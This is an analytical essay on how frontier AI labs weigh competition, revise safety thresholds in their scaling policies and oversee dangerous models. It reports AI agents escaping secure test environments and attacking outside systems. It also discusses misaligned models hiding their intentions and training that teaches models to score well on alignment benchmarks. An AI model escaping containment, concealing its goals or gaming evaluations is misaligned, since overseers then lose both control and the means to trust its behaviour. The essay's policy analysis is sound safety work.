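| A | 0.500% | 0.050 points | 0.550% |
| B | 0.550% | 0.055 points | 0.605% |
| C | 0.605% | 0.061 points | 0.666% |
| D | 0.666% | 0.067 points | 0.732% |
| E | 0.732% | 0.073 points | 0.805% |

All five have followed the rule, and the risk has risen by 61%. After four such rounds it would be about 3.4%, nearly seven times the starting level. An absolute limit would prevent this. If the public would accept a total risk of 0.5% from the five companies, each could be allowed 0.1%. But somebody has to divide up that total, and no company can do that for its competitors.

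### What the companies' clauses allow

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards an imminent global catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version widened this exception, allowing the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Under the current policy, Anthropic instead promises a modest set of safeguards whatever happens, and an appendix lists three situations in which it would do more.

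| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model past its automated-research threshold, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that strong argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it can |
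| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These promises don't cover the case the argument is about. If one careless rival is close behind, Anthropic has no clear lead and can't show that all its rivals are careful, so neither promise to delay applies. A single secretive competitor could have the same effect. The gap already matters because Anthropic announced in November that it had met the automated-research threshold. Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI was starting to help build its own successors across the industry. That makes it hard to claim clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that meets the threshold.

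If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors in its Risk Report. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its marginal contribution is limited. This promise is valuable because a lab could easily use its small share to obscure a large total risk.

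OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets it lower a safeguard requirement it has already set if it rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

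The requirement to stay more protective than the rival would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attacks and the rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could drop to 55% and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent that, but OpenAI judges whether it is met, and an attacker who already has the rival's model may gain little from OpenAI's. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should also consider the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The same conditions do not apply there, so a careless rival could influence OpenAI's standard without OpenAI announcing it.

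Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it in April 2025. The clause may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework in August 2026.

### How long does a lead last?

Mythos Preview is the best recent test of whether rivals will build a comparable model anyway. Epoch AI's estimates imply that it led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability by about four months, and some outside tests suggested that OpenAI had caught up within about five weeks of Anthropic's announcement. So the claim that rivals will build one anyway is largely right, and a company that holds back alone can expect to delay such a model by months at most.

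At Anterola and colleagues' illustrative rate, a lab that held a model back throughout a four-month lead over its competitors would still avoid about $22 billion of expected harm, and even a much shorter lead would avoid billions.

The argument also assumes that the rivals' timetable is fixed, but a leader can speed it up. Rivals can use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Willison (2026) quotes Amodei's call for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations", and OpenAI announced on its *Security* news page on 30 September that it had disrupted a coordinated campaign. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how much time its imitators save. A successful launch also shows competitors what is possible and helps them raise money. Amodei concedes in his November essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

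Distillation requires access to a model's answers, so it is a much stronger reason against releasing a model generally than against training it and giving a few vetted users access to it.

Rivals did not wait for each other in 2026. OpenAI kept improving its cyber models while Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Axios reported that Anthropic had just insisted it did not need one. Anthropic then released upgraded models two days before Astra went on sale. Anthropic did pause that summer, but because of how its own models behaved rather than because of OpenAI's caution. The November delays are too recent to show how competitors will respond.

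OpenAI and Anthropic were both still at the frontier after their delays over Astra and Mythos Preview. This counts against the idea that any unilateral delay means losing the race, though it is weak evidence about the effect of a year-long delay.

### Are the rivals really worse?

The claim that rivals are less careful is strongest when the rivals publish their models' weights, because nobody can add a filter to every copy after release. It is much weaker when OpenAI and Anthropic make it about each other. Both have had models attack outside systems, and Anthropic also had the long gap in its bioweapon filters. Neither company's record is so much better that the world would clearly be safer with that company in the lead.

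Many American policymakers see China as the rival that matters. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a fear that a unilateral slowdown would give the lead to Chinese developers, whose open-weight models were catching up. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

The risk of losing America's lead to China is a serious reason not to leave the field for years, but a weaker reason to skip security. If a company trains a more powerful model behind protections like Anthropic's ASL-3, which were not meant to stop the most capable states, it may extend America's lead but also give China a better model to steal. Delaying to improve security could therefore protect the lead.

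### What would a cautious company lose?

Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier depends on what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competitors copy it. For example, he says he asks recruits who join because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

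That mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't require a company to continue past its own threshold. A well-explained pause could also attract recruits. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of its researchers would have left without the company's August pause. Amodei also says that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully.

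The claim about safety research has a similar weakness. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too limited to reveal much about alignment, and that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". A company with such models could do useful safety research for some time without building the next one. The longer it stopped, the more it would need revenue to pay for the research and stronger models to study, since methods that work on today's models may fail on later ones.

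Suppose a careful company's model adds 0.10 percentage points to the annual risk of catastrophe, and its release adds another 0.05 by making rivals move faster. The last step of the argument, that carrying on is safer, then holds only if the company's absence would add more than 0.15 points, for example because customers would move to a less protected model. Companies publish assessments of their own models' risk, but I know of none that publishes numbers for the risk added by speeding up rivals or by its own absence.

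If the delay is only a few weeks, all three quantities shrink, and the lost influence shrinks most, because few customers or policymakers abandon a company over a late product. Competition is therefore a much better reason for a lab to be in the industry than for it to launch on any particular date.

### Arming defenders first

A better reason to build a dangerous model early is that people who protect computers can use it before attackers have anything similar. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described a "defender's window", a possibly brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage. Anthropic had acted on the same idea in April with Project Glasswing.

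If a lab's nearest rival is four months behind, building the model first gives defenders up to four months to fix weaknesses that they would not otherwise have. This head start lasts only while attackers lack the model, so it is a reason to train the model, secure it and share it with vetted users, and a reason against selling it to everyone at once. A few months also helps less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, because a software company can send out a patch in days, while a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute.

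### An argument that everyone can use

OpenAI and Anthropic can each justify continuing by citing competition from each other and from China. The least careful developer can say that the others have already made the danger unavoidable. If all of them accept this argument, none will stop, and each company's decision to continue will be used to justify the next company's.

Defenders of the argument can reply that it may still be true for one of the companies. If five drivers each claim to be the safest, one of them is right. But the public can't tell which company is the most cautious from what each believes about itself, just as a passenger can't pick the safest driver from the claims alone.

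The interests of whoever calls for a slowdown also matter. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for one, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A rule that slows every lab equally tends to preserve the leader's position. Such a rule may still be good, but this is a good reason to have someone other than the leader write it.

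Williams and Freund instead object that the argument ignores how a pause would affect everyone else. A pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and it might have pushed governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the launch is unlikely to have that effect. Even so, Williams and Freund on balance prefer Anthropic's openness to a promise they already doubted it would keep. They add that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should, by its own logic, press harder for regulation.

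### Acting together

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It does not say when anyone should slow down.

The published version of the open letter lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Willison reports 1,324 by early August. Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would also like labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

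Axios called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing even if the other is certain to slow down, so only an enforced penalty changes the outcome. Many of the signatories seem to describe a milder problem, which game theorists call an assurance game. Each player in an assurance game would willingly slow down if it could be sure the others would too, so reliable verification may be enough. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors makes sense only in this second game. Which game the companies are in probably depends on how much money is at stake when they have to decide whether to slow down.

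Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the essay the same day.

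Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies that make them in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that subscribers get a less valuable product when rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition. The plaintiffs also cite the July letter as an early sign of coordination, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

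The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which rivals "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Public statements of support made on the same day are fairly weak evidence of a binding deal, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to worry about the conversations that a coordinated slowdown would need.

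Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI could begin without waiting for an exemption or new legislation. Part of the work can start without one. OpenAI can pause its own training without consulting anyone, for example, and on 26 September Fortune reported that it was doing so for a second time, after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment.

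President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

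An accord like this does not remove the pressure to race, but audits could help the companies trust each other. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' protections only if it has strong evidence that those protections are good, and for now it has to rely largely on what the competitors choose to publish. Independent evaluators inside every frontier company could supply that evidence without the companies having to negotiate a common pace of development. Each company could then know whether the others were holding back when it decided whether to do so itself.

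## Have labs moved their thresholds as models approached them?

Auditors can check whether a lab follows its safety policy, but the lab can rewrite the policy. Labs have done this several times within weeks of a model reaching, or nearly reaching, the threshold concerned. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and announced another rewrite in August 2026.

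A lab may correct a threshold that it set badly, tighten one after learning that a danger is worse than it thought, or loosen one because a model is about to cross it. The announcement seldom settles which of these happened, because a lab under pressure will also call its change a correction. The timing of the change helps to identify the reason, as does whether an equally strict rule replaced the old one.

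| Change | Old rule | New rule | How close a model was | Company's reason | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: release | No release if still High after safeguards; no further development if still Critical | High needs sufficient safeguards before release; Critical also needs them during development | "On the cusp" of High in biology two months earlier | Two clear levels, each tied to specific duties | No fixed limit on the risk that remains |
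| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion | Tracked, with the same limits | Usage rules and investigations | At Medium, the highest rating that allowed release | Did not meet new criteria for severe harm | Google and the EU treat manipulation as a severe risk |
| Anthropic, May 2025: ASL-3 security | Excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | Excludes all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Eight days before ASL-3 first applied | Jailbreaks are a likelier route to mass misuse than theft | One insider could publish the weights |
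| Anthropic, February 2026: pausing | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Safeguards it can manage alone; delay promised only in certain competitive situations | Two weeks after it called one threshold hard to rule out | A lone pause could leave the least careful developers in front | The company can withdraw a promise just when it matters |
| Anthropic, February to July 2026: automated research | Automating entry-level research, or dramatic acceleration | Replacing the whole research staff, or doubling the pace of progress | About 1.97 times the old pace in July, by METR's later calculation | Earlier wording was ambiguous | Removes the early warning |
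| Anthropic, May 2026: novel weapons | Broader wording | Replacing scarce experts | Two weeks before Mythos 5 | Closer fit to the main threat | Overlooks other routes to a weapon |
| Google, April 2026: tracked levels | Critical levels and alert thresholds | Adds lower levels for some dangers | Unclear from public documents | Covers significant risks short of critical | Alert thresholds can still move |

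### OpenAI's limit on remaining risk

Under the framework OpenAI (2023) published in December, staff rated each model from Low to Critical, both with and without safeguards. OpenAI could not release a model that still rated High with safeguards, and it had to stop developing one that still rated Critical.

In April 2025, OpenAI began to base its rules on what a model can do and on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Fortune described this as a move from releasing nothing above medium risk to considering high-risk models. That overstates the change, because the old medium limit applied to a model's risk score with safeguards in place. Under either version, OpenAI could have sold a model able to help a novice make a pathogen if the filters worked well enough.

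OpenAI gave up its fixed standard for whether safeguards work well enough. Suppose a model's filters stop 95% of attempts to get dangerous help. Under the old rule, staff had to decide whether the model with its filters still met the written definition of High, and an attacker who succeeds one time in twenty might show that it did. Under the new rule, they have to decide whether 95% is enough, with no definition to compare it with.

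OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that safety would increasingly depend on "having the right real-world safeguards in place". This has some merit, since one new jailbreak can suddenly invalidate a guarded model's good score. Fixed scores also have another weakness. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, pointed out at the time that a company can treat them as boxes to tick and "nullify the value of the safety requirements".

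But OpenAI could have fixed the scoring and kept a limit on the remaining risk. It dropped the limit two months after reporting that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with biological threats, and three months before it treated ChatGPT Agent as High. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI would have had to rate Astra, with its safeguards in place, Medium or lower for cybersecurity before selling it. It may have been able to do so, but it published no such rating.

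### The removal of persuasion

The same update removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said it would address that risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. In February 2025, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5 had rated the model Medium for persuasion. If the rating had been one level higher, OpenAI would have needed safeguards that brought it back down to Medium before releasing the model.

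Persuasion never fit well in OpenAI's safety framework, because a persuasive chatbot does most of its damage gradually, over many conversations, and a company can usually respond before the harm becomes irreversible. OpenAI could therefore have had good reasons to move it out that were unrelated to GPT-4.5. But Google added a critical level for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, and the EU's code of practice requires companies to assess that risk. OpenAI itself now lists manipulation as a systemic risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

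### What has come of the August rewrite

By August 2026, OpenAI's practice had become stricter than its framework. Before that summer, it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and had not monitored some other training and testing that involved tools. After the Hugging Face incident, it extended the monitoring and required stronger isolation. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun the rewrite.

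OpenAI has so far published several posts but apparently no new framework. On 1 September, it supplied the missing Critical standard for cybersecurity when it designated Astra. On 28 September, it published early guidelines for safety cases but was still working on a framework to codify them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes protections for each stage, from isolated test environments during research to monitoring after release. The April 2025 framework was apparently still in force in early December.

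These posts describe real tightening, but a lab can abandon a practice it has described more easily than a rule. It also matters who will apply the new rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Both accounts are consistent with responsibility having been divided by subject, which can work if someone still assesses the combined risk.

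### Anthropic's change to ASL-3 security

Anthropic revised its policy twice in the eight weeks before it first applied ASL-3. On 31 March 2025, it dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities don't come grouped in neat levels, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same update tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons.

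The change of 14 May was narrower but harder to defend. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it had to stop. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Eight days later, it applied the standard to Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from many people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to make that possible. It considered the few employees who could steal the weights a small part of the risk. This comparison of probabilities is fair, but it omits that Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, whereas an employee who published the weights would permanently give everyone a model without safeguards.

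The timing was probably not a coincidence. Anthropic had revised the policy three times in the 20 months before it activated ASL-3, and if it had chosen the dates at random, there would have been about a 4% chance of any falling in the last eight days. But the timing doesn't show the motive. Staff who are about to apply a standard read it closely, and they may find a requirement that serves no purpose or one they can't meet in time.

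If Anthropic needed more time, it didn't have to change the standard. Its existing rules already required it to act promptly when a model needed ASL-3 protections that it couldn't yet fully implement. It could have released Opus 4 under those rules and disclosed the gap. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts that good evidence can justify a more lenient rule, but thinks the bar should be much higher, especially when a company changes a rule in response to a pending event. Anthropic's explanation doesn't meet that bar, even if the added danger from Opus 4 was small.

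### The end of the promise to pause

In 2024, Anthropic described its policy as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". It ended that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and improve the rest, but its main argument for dropping the commitment was competition.

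Supporters of the change argue that the policy was always provisional. They had hoped that voluntary promises would lead to laws binding every developer, but few such laws followed. They also think an automatic pause gives a company's own testers a strong reason to conclude that no model has crossed the threshold, and that a milder consequence might produce more honest findings.

Critics reply that people relied on the promise, and that some took jobs at Anthropic or defended it because they believed the promise was binding. Anthropic could have made the whole commitment depend on its rivals from the start, but it wrote only limited exceptions into the first two versions. If its leaders can withdraw the promise whenever they think a pause would be a mistake, they will pause only when they would have done so without the promise.

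Anthropic could always have changed its old promise with the board's approval, so the new version removed less protection than a comparison of the two texts suggests. But under the old wording, anyone could have accused the company of breaking its word if it had gone ahead without adequate safeguards. Now a critic has to argue that Anthropic's judgement was poor, which is much harder to establish from outside.

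Anthropic has since behaved better than a reader of the new policy might have expected. It interrupted some training in the summer of 2026 and postponed pretraining in November, although it cited no clause that required either step. Outsiders cannot tell from the policy whether six weeks was long enough.

### Moving the line for automated research

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it can fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but conceded that this assessment was more subjective than the company would like.

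Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the AI R&D-4 threshold and kept a much higher one. The change removed little protection immediately. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them, but it had already chosen to publish such a report for Opus 4.6, and its Risk Reports now serve a similar purpose. However, the policy lost an early threshold, and Anthropic writes in the current version that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

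Anthropic then clarified the higher threshold twice. In February, it had referred to compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.1, from 2 April, five days before it announced Mythos Preview, it specified that it meant the progress of models, not the productivity of researchers, which is easier to double.

The July revision addressed a case in which progress would have slowed without AI. Suppose researchers had used up the easy ideas, so that progress without AI would have fallen to 60% of its old pace, and AI raised it to 120%. Anthropic decided that this would not count, even though AI would have doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, because the slowdown from other causes might keep offsetting the help from AI, and progress might never accelerate out of control.

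That is a reasonable definition of runaway progress. But in this example half of all progress depends on AI, so a misaligned model would have many chances to influence its successors whether or not the overall pace had doubled. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. He was more concerned about the May revision of the novel-weapons threshold, which focuses on replacing scarce experts. He considers that a sensible main scenario, but worries about ignoring other ways a model could help. Fable 5 launched two weeks later with almost all biology requests blocked, so the narrower wording probably had little immediate effect on the public model.

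These clarifications made the automated-research threshold harder to cross while models were approaching it. But in November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, even though it could have redefined the threshold again. This is good evidence that the company was at least partly trying to describe the danger more accurately, and not just to keep its models below the threshold.

### Google, and a danger that all three companies demoted

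Google DeepMind, by contrast, does not appear to have raised a threshold just before one of its models reached it. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies. Google released its first framework that month and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The last two revisions mostly added dangers and levels. Google added manipulation five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework.

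Google also has less need to rewrite its framework, which already lets staff move alert thresholds and accept weaker security in some cases. A company with that much discretion can loosen its standards without publishing a new version, so a revision history that shows no loosening is only modestly reassuring.

Within six months, all three companies weakened or dropped their thresholds for models that can survive and copy themselves without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint" that calls for more testing but no automatic safeguards, having decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not justify ASL-3. Google dropped its separate autonomy threshold in February 2025 and introduced levels for deceptive reasoning. In April, OpenAI moved autonomous replication to its research categories, where the High and Critical rules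 don't apply.

The companies may have been right that the early thresholds were too low, since a model that can rent a server and copy itself there isn't necessarily dangerous. But *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that the 2024 policy was left with nothing on models escaping or scheming except a note that replication might deserve attention. After agents broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic had to improvise much of their response, that gap looks more serious than the removal of persuasion.

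### Corrections, pressure and tightening

Anthropic's other changes in October 2024 are the most convincing corrections. The company had finished one round of tests three days past its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months because the short deadline encouraged rushed work. It also dropped a rule requiring its tests to leave a sixfold margin of computing power before a model became dangerous, because nobody could make such precise predictions. A company that relaxes a rule after failing to meet it deserves some suspicion, but Anthropic disclosed the lapses, judged that they had posed minimal risk, and gave reasons that would have been just as good before it missed the deadline.

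Pressure explains the insider exclusion and the end of the pause commitment better than a need to improve the rules does. Both help explain the change to OpenAI's release rule. Its scoring method needed repair, but that did not require removing the limit on remaining risk. Both also help explain the changes to the automated research thresholds. Anthropic had good reasons to clarify the upper threshold, but these don't explain why it left no lower one.

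Most of the tightening has been in reporting and oversight. Anthropic added regular Risk Reports in February 2026, and in April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The main exception is OpenAI's monitoring and isolation rules, which it adopted after its models had attacked another company. Overall, the two companies have become less willing to promise in advance that they will stop building a dangerous model, though they are more willing to explain its risks.

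In July 2026, Anthropic loosened its reporting rules to let each Risk Report describe the company's position as of up to 30 days before publication, so that staff could be more thorough. The August report used all 30 days, so its assessment ended before Anthropic disclosed that summer's break-ins. Mowshowitz said that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now felt like "quite a while".

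### Serious but not literal

Mowshowitz writes that he takes these policies seriously but no longer literally. He expects a company to change a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects the company to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed a threshold, even when it hasn't.

Events in 2026 support the second expectation fairly well. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, although its policy has no threshold for cyberattack. The evidence for the first expectation is more mixed. Anthropic's treatment of autonomous replication fits it closely. But the company applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 without proof that the model was dangerous, and OpenAI designated Astra Critical although it could have raised the Critical threshold instead.

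If Mowshowitz is right, safety depends on how well a company can recognise a harmless crossing. Suppose a company sets aside ten thresholds, with a 5% chance of harm each time. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one leads to harm is about 40%. Mowshowitz would prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think the crossing shouldn't count, and to accept some real sacrifices to do so. He doesn't want to forbid all loosening, because companies would then never write strict rules.

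His second expectation is also more reassuring about hacking than about misalignment. A jump in hacking ability shows up in tests, so a company can see the risk without a written threshold. But a misaligned model that hides its intentions may look harmless until it acts, so a company that waits for obvious danger would have no reason to stop it before then.

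## Why might a lab set its threshold too high, and what could correct it?

A threshold is too high if it lets a company skip a safeguard that the people exposed to the danger would choose, or that an impartial judge would consider worth its cost. These standards can conflict. Suppose a delay would cost a model's customers $4 billion and prevent $3 billion of expected harm to people who never use the model. Those people would choose the delay, since they pay nothing for it, but an impartial judge would reject it. The impartial judge's standard is fairer, and it makes it harder for critics to show that a lab's threshold is too high.

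Nobody knows the probabilities well enough to calculate the right threshold. Critics therefore argue mainly by identifying pressures that would lead almost any company to accept too much risk, then looking for signs of those pressures in what the labs do.

### Other people's losses and the company's money

The most basic reason a lab might set its threshold too high is that most of the harm would fall on outsiders. In the earlier example, a company with $50 billion at stake would tolerate 200 times as much risk as society should.

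The best argument against expecting labs to set the threshold too high is that a catastrophe that killed billions would probably kill the people who run AI companies and their families, and no profit would make up for that. This is convincing for the very worst outcomes, but an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would probably miss every executive. Staff are also paid for taking the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that a loss of control could harm outside scientists too, but they stand to gain much less than company employees from going faster.

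Revenue and investors add to the pressure. In September 2026, Amodei warned that a swarm of misaligned agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC story. Anthropic went public two months later. Karpf, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), had already complained that Amodei was very concerned, but not concerned enough to delay going public. Amodei accepts part of the criticism, writing that commercial incentives can cause "a race to the bottom".

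Selling shares doesn't make a model more dangerous, though, and the money can pay for security. It matters more whether investors punish caution afterwards, and so far they haven't. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the morning it announced its training delay. OpenAI paused training twice while it was reportedly preparing its own sale. But no frontier developer has tested how investors would respond to a year's delay. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

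### Who has to prove what

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's rocket boosters, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared the cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints, and wanted to launch only at 53°F (12°C) or above. Their evidence was patchy, since the worst leak so far had happened on the coldest launch but another had happened on a warm day. NASA managers challenged the data, Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, when they normally had to prove a launch was safe.

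AI companies have sometimes put the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra. Companies find this harder to do when the risk is misalignment. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. An employee who wants to stop a model therefore can't cite an agreed test that it failed, while colleagues who want to continue can cite good scores on alignment benchmarks, even though training may simply have taught the model to do well on them.

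Labs can reply that if they had to prove a model safe, they could never train or deploy one, since nobody can prove that a model will never cause a catastrophe. That is why Anthropic's recommendations ask for a "strong argument" instead of proof. But this standard helps only if whoever judges the argument has nothing to gain from accepting it.

### Optimists build the technology

Suppose five equally qualified researchers put the chance that a new kind of AI will cause a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. Their average is about 5.3%. If everyone who thinks the chance is above 2% refuses to help build it, the three who take the job have an average estimate of about 0.5%, a tenth of the full group's. This gap appears even though all five gave honest estimates, and the three at the company may never notice that the people who would have disagreed with them work somewhere else.

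Resignations make this worse. If the most worried of the three leaves, the average among those still at the lab falls to 0.3%. Axios named four senior people in ethics, safety or alignment who had left OpenAI by August 2026, including its head of safety systems. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety and later spoke at a protest outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. Nolan reports that several other prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company in recent months.

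A person's position in an organization can have a similar effect. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated *Challenger*, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

Amodei writes in his November essay that with the right choices companies can make the risks of AI "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. The need to justify that strategy may explain why Amodei holds the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

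A better reply from the labs is that many people joined them because they were afraid of AI, and many who still work there are worried, as the Axios interviews in November suggest. Another is that critics select themselves too, since someone who expects a catastrophe is more likely to become a campaigner. Both replies are fair and make the size of the bias uncertain, but the critics don't decide whether to train the next model. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests relying on principles that limit the damage if the person following them is wrong, and that help people tell a justified race from "a hubristic self-delusion".

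### Getting used to incidents

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules when they launched *Challenger*. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken them to keep to a schedule. The shuttle's rubber sealing rings first came back damaged in 1981, although the design did not allow for any damage. Engineers studied the problem, found reasons to think it was tolerable and recorded it as an acceptable risk. When the rings came back with more damage on later flights, the engineers judged it against what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

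Surviving a risk several times is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. At a rate of one loss in 68 flights, NASA had about a 70% chance of completing its first 24 shuttle flights without a loss. It did so, then lost *Challenger* on the 25th.

The same applies to AI incidents. Suppose a manager thinks the chance that an escape from a test environment causes a disaster is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. After ten harmless escapes, the manager should still think the 5% figure has about a 40% chance of being right, down from 50%. Someone who has dealt with ten harmless escapes will probably feel much safer than this small change justifies.

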